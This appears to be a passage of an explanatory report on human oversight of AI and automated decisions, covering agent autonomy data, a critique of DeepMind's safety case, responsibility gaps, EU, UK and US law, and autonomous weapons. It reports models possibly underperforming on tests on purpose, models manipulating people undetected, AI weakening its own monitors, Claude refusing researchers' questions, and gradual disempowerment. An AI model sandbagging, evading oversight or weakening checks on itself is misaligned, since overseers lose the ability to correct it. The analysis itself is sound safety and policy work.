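Feng and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents in general. An independent body would issue a certificate so other developers know how autonomously an agent behaves. For an agent that keeps learning, the certificate would have to expire or cover the update procedure as well.

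### How users extend autonomy in practice

International experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended that developers relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates its reliability. Individual users are less strict and stop checking when they feel comfortable.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its agents from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

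Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the second method may be a better use of their attention. But the figures don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. They may also have interrupted more because they were giving the agent harder tasks.

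The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is closer to earned autonomy, because measured performance improved as supervision fell. Still, a success rate measures whether the agent finished the job, and an agent can finish the job while also deleting something it shouldn't.

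Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

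Interrupting a system can't undo an irreversible action, so a user who wants to approve fewer actions could start by dropping approval for reversible ones and keeping it for the rest. By Anthropic's estimate, this would mean fewer than one request for every 100 actions.

### Human oversight needs evidence too

When a company removes one check, its safety case usually relies on the people who remain, such as those who read the monthly sample. Barrett and colleagues found this part missing from one of the most detailed public safety cases for an AI model. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it had goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument.

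DeepMind reasoned that to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth (the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans could) and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that the model had neither. The reviewers thought the tests were only weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, partly because nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness all measured whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file. DeepMind also acknowledged, but did not rule out, that the model might have done badly on purpose.

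DeepMind's claim about stealth assumes that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at hiding to cause such harm. The reviewers found that this assumption rested mainly on a short paragraph of reasoning. They gave Knight Capital and CrowdStrike as counterexamples, since in both cases an ordinary change did enormous damage and nobody had to hide anything. DeepMind also hadn't specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down.

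The reviewers also doubted that people would supervise an AI as well as they supervise a colleague. An AI works faster and produces more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In one of DeepMind's tests, models influenced people's decisions undetected 35 to 56% of the time. DeepMind had listed several of these problems, but had not shown that the remaining risk was acceptable.

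The reviewers object that DeepMind assumed oversight was effective when it should have supported that claim with evidence. This doesn't show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a deployment decision would need. They also praised the company for publishing enough detail for outsiders to criticise.

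They suggest measuring how well reviewers and monitoring software perform in realistic conditions, including when a system is trying to get past them, and showing that the different checks don't fail together. Showing this is harder when AI systems help write the monitoring code, because a model could weaken the checks on itself or its successor. A developer could guard against this by having people plant some errors without the AI's help and counting how many the monitor catches.

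## Who answers for a decision, and what the law requires

Some arguments for keeping a human reviewer don't depend on whether the person is more accurate than the model. If the evidence described in the previous section shows that a lender's model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers, a reviewer is hard to justify as a way of catching errors. But somebody still has to answer for a bad decision, and the applicant may deserve a hearing from someone who can change it. Some researchers also worry about what happens to a society that hands over thousands of decisions to automated systems, even if each handover was sensible.

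### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm that nobody is to blame for. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could control it and foresee roughly what it would do. A manufacturer answers for a badly designed brake, and a driver answers for speeding. But a machine that keeps learning in use comes to follow rules that its manufacturer didn't write and its owner can't predict.

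Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies this to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, it would be a war crime. But the programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose unexpected targets, the commander didn't order this attack, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so armies shouldn't use such weapons. His conclusion would hold even if the aircraft made fewer mistakes than pilots.

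Both arguments are most convincing for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Often people can foresee the kind of harm without knowing when it will happen. The engineers of the cooling controller BCOOLER couldn't know which setting it would choose at a given moment, but they knew it would sometimes choose badly, so they wrote limits. Likewise, a commander who sends out a weapon that misidentifies one target in 100 can answer for accepting that risk, even though he couldn't know which target it would be.

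The gap can also arise with systems that don't learn. Knight Capital's router didn't learn, but it is hard to name one person responsible for the firm's losses, because they came from mistakes that programmers, a technician and managers made over seven years. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than machine learning.

### What would make human control meaningful

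Campaigners against autonomous weapons have asked for "meaningful human control" since about 2013, usually without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

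A system can meet both conditions without a person approving each action. A car's emergency brake could meet them because it stops for a child faster than the driver could, as the driver would want, and the engineers who tested it know when it fails. A loan officer who approves every recommendation by reflex could fail both, because her approval doesn't make the decisions more responsive to good reasons and she doesn't understand the model.

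A system that learns can stop meeting the conditions within months. The analyst who understood version 11 of a credit model may not understand version 12, so someone has to check the tracing condition again after each important update. The knowledge may also be split between the lender's engineers, who know the model, and its officers, who know the applicants, so that perhaps nobody knows enough about both to answer for a refusal.

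The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons count. A bank's shareholders, its regulator and its applicants want different things from a credit model, and a model that closely follows the shareholders' reasons may treat applicants badly.

### Liability without an approver

A company can be liable for a decision that no employee approved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Knight Capital also paid a penalty for trades that no employee had approved.

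The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan because of a faulty credit model.

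Liability of this kind compensates people and gives the company a reason to prevent further errors. It wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for a killing. But the law can make a particular person responsible without requiring them to approve each decision. The American market access rule that Knight broke requires the chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year. A chief executive can pay for better controls, which a junior employee who approves each order usually can't do.

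Adding an approver can also put the blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little control over what happened, takes the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also found that the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during tests, and that the company did too little to check that its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

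The driver did something wrong, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, as Bainbridge had warned decades earlier. If the law punishes only the last person who could have stepped in, a company has little reason to ask whether anyone could do that job well.

### Being heard, before or after the decision

A refused applicant may have relevant information that the model lacked. For example, a self-employed designer might explain that her income fell last year because she was on maternity leave. Hearing her could make the decision more accurate. But many people think she should get a hearing even if the answer stays the same, because the decision affects her life and she should be able to understand and dispute it. For the same reason, they would object to a court that convicted people without a trial, however accurate its software was.

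In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted that this justifies a general right to have a person decide. Human officials often don't listen, and the reasons they give may not be their actual reasons. Huq thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. The two rights could also be combined by letting software make the first decision, as long as the applicant can then get reasons and reach a person with the power to change the decision.

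Appeals after a decision can correct more errors than human approval before it, depending mainly on how many people appeal. Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims a year and 500 of those refusals are wrong. If staff check every refusal in advance and catch 14% of the errors, about the rate in Anthropic's test of human approval, they correct 70. If the office instead sends out refusals at once, and 30% of wrongly refused claimants and 3% of rightly refused claimants appeal, staff receive 435 appeals. They have time to read these carefully, and if they recognise 90% of the wrong refusals among them, they correct 135.

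Appeals correct nearly twice as many errors as advance checks, with about 4% as many reviews. But if fewer than 16% of wrongly refused claimants appealed, advance checks would correct more. Even if 30% appeal, 365 people never get the money they are owed, and they may well be the people who find official letters hardest to deal with. The office could raise the appeal rate by explaining each refusal clearly and making it easy to reply. An appeal is useless if the decision can't be undone, as with a missile strike.

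A person who reviews an appeal can correct only that decision, so someone also has to count the successful appeals and fix the rules that caused the errors. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, although many had worked for only part of it. From 2017, tribunal members cancelled some of the debts because the method had no legal basis. The government accepted those rulings but kept using the method on everyone else. It later agreed to refund about A$720 million.

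### Control lost in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and others, is about the combined effect of delegating many decisions to AI. Chin and colleagues summarise its argument that, even if no AI system seizes power, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want because of the incentives they operate under, until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

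Suppose a town council lets software sort housing applications, then draft the budget, then summarise residents' letters. The councillors approve each step, and each saves money. Ten years later they still vote on everything, but the officials who could write a budget without the software have left, and most of what the councillors know about residents comes from the summaries.

A person who approves each decision offers little protection against this, because no single decision looks wrong. A city can delegate a great deal without losing control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that losing it at one level needn't mean losing it at a higher one. A city that lets software time its traffic lights still controls its transport policy. The council would lose control at the higher level if it wanted a different budget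 and could no longer produce one. It could check that it still can by having staff write part of the budget by hand every few years.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's. They argue mainly from incentives, and the council can't use their argument to determine how many delegations are too many. But it does give the institution a reason to keep the ability to reverse some decisions, even when software makes each one well.

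### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it in a safe state, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

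Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Human oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this for police and border control.

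The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers Elish, because an organisation would be at fault if it gave the job to someone who had no power to do it.

None of these rules apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the fields listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It cites late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready as the reasons for the delay.

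The delay could last much longer for some systems. A system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could install a credit model in 2027 and stay outside Article 14 as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Retraining the model on new data arguably doesn't change its design, even though it can change whom the lender refuses. American regulators handle this better for medical devices by asking manufacturers to plan such updates in advance.

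### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already prohibits wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, as the law firm TLT explains. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or the law allows it. In those cases, the person can generally obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result, according to another firm, Matheson.

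The word "wholly" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since a company could add a person who always agrees with the software. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score and got only a broad outline. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

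In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that there would be a risk of "circumventing" Article 22 of the GDPR if the credit agency SCHUFA were treated as only preparing a decision that the bank then adopted. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

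Regulators and courts have since applied the ruling. In September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant without their consent where others used the scores for automated decisions. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* describes a case about a refused mobile phone contract in which the CJEU confirmed its approach. PPC Land reports that a German court found SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%.

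It is still hard to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. If a loan officer refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, she may be following the score, or she may have read each file and found that the score was usually right. The bank could find out by giving her test files with falsely low scores. If she refuses those applicants too, she is basing her decisions on the score.

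The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the member states early this year appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The current text still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

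### Permission with safeguards in Britain, reasons in America

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company has been able to make most wholly automated decisions since February 2026 without fitting one of the three exceptions. The company must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

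The act counts a decision as wholly automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make rules about what that phrase means. Having a reviewer who never changes a decision should therefore not exempt a company from the law.

Britain has in effect chosen to let people appeal automated decisions rather than require a person to approve them first. In the benefits example, that works well only if enough people appeal. The government could require companies to publish how many people contest automated decisions and how many succeed, which would show whether the safeguard works.

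Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons if she asks, whether a person or a model made the decision. The act doesn't entitle her to have a person review the decision. Reasons let her correct a wrong figure or pay off a debt before she applies elsewhere, but they are less useful if the model made a wrong decision from correct figures.

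### Autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department policy, not an act of Congress. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

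This doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. The directive also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some defences against incoming missiles are exempt from these reviews if an operator supervises them, because an attack may come too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

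Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The talks in Geneva take place under a convention on inhumane weapons that works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that added consultations in New York, where no country has a veto. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there still isn't one. Many countries favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. Governments disagree about how much human control to require and whether existing law is enough.

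### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also try to set limits through contracts. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon rejected any limits imposed by a private contractor. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of certain military contracts.

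Anthropic argues that AI models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon says private companies shouldn't constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The government also told the court that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation.

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a judge in California ruled the first designation illegal. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, as the Associated Press reports in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

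The rulings differ because the two laws have different requirements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a bad motive, which neither court found. The majority in Washington held that the second requires only a reasonable concern about the product. The government's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

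In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case.

Neither court ruled on whether a machine may choose whom to attack. The Pentagon has a point that voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and commanders need to know in advance what their equipment won't do. Anthropic also has a point, because a developer may know better than its customer how often a model fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition doesn't resolve the dispute, because it doesn't specify whose reasons should guide a weapon when its maker and user disagree. Congress could resolve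 it by setting a legal limit that binds both.

### Rules that ask for more than people can do

Almost all these rules assume that people can oversee a machine if the law tells them to. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make things worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the human overseer as the safeguard. Wilson and colleagues quote him as calling this a "loophole" that lets agencies "shirk accountability".

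Wilson and colleagues add that the law can reward companies for including a human in name only. Under the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, a company could have reduced its liability by adding someone to click "approve", because the directive did not cover systems in which a person played a role.

The table compares what each rule asks people to do with the evidence it requires that they can do it.

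| Rule | What people must be able to do | Evidence required that they can |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be "effective", but there is no agreed test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Intervene when someone contests a permitted automated decision | None specified |
| UK act of 2025 | The same | None specified, though ministers can define meaningful involvement |
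| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Realistic testing of the weapon, and controls that operators understand |

Green's criticism applies most strongly to Article 14. The article mentions automation bias, but people who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that even setting a clear standard for effective oversight is hard. Without one, a company could formally comply by providing a training course and a stop button, even if its reviewers missed most errors.

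Article 22 and the British act do better in one respect. A person who handles an appeal has a specific complaint to investigate and usually some new information, and that is when human reviewers are most likely to improve on a machine. But the rules help only the people who complain.

Oversight sometimes works, and Green's evidence doesn't rule that out. Some of the bail judges discussed earlier improved on the algorithm, and better information helped reviewers stop more of an agent's unsafe actions. Green objects to laws that assume oversight will work. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan.

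A regulator could apply the first part of this to a lender under Article 14. The lender would have to report how many planted errors its reviewers caught and explain why that was enough. If they caught too few, the lender couldn't claim that the reviewers made the system safe. It would have to improve the reviews or find another safeguard.
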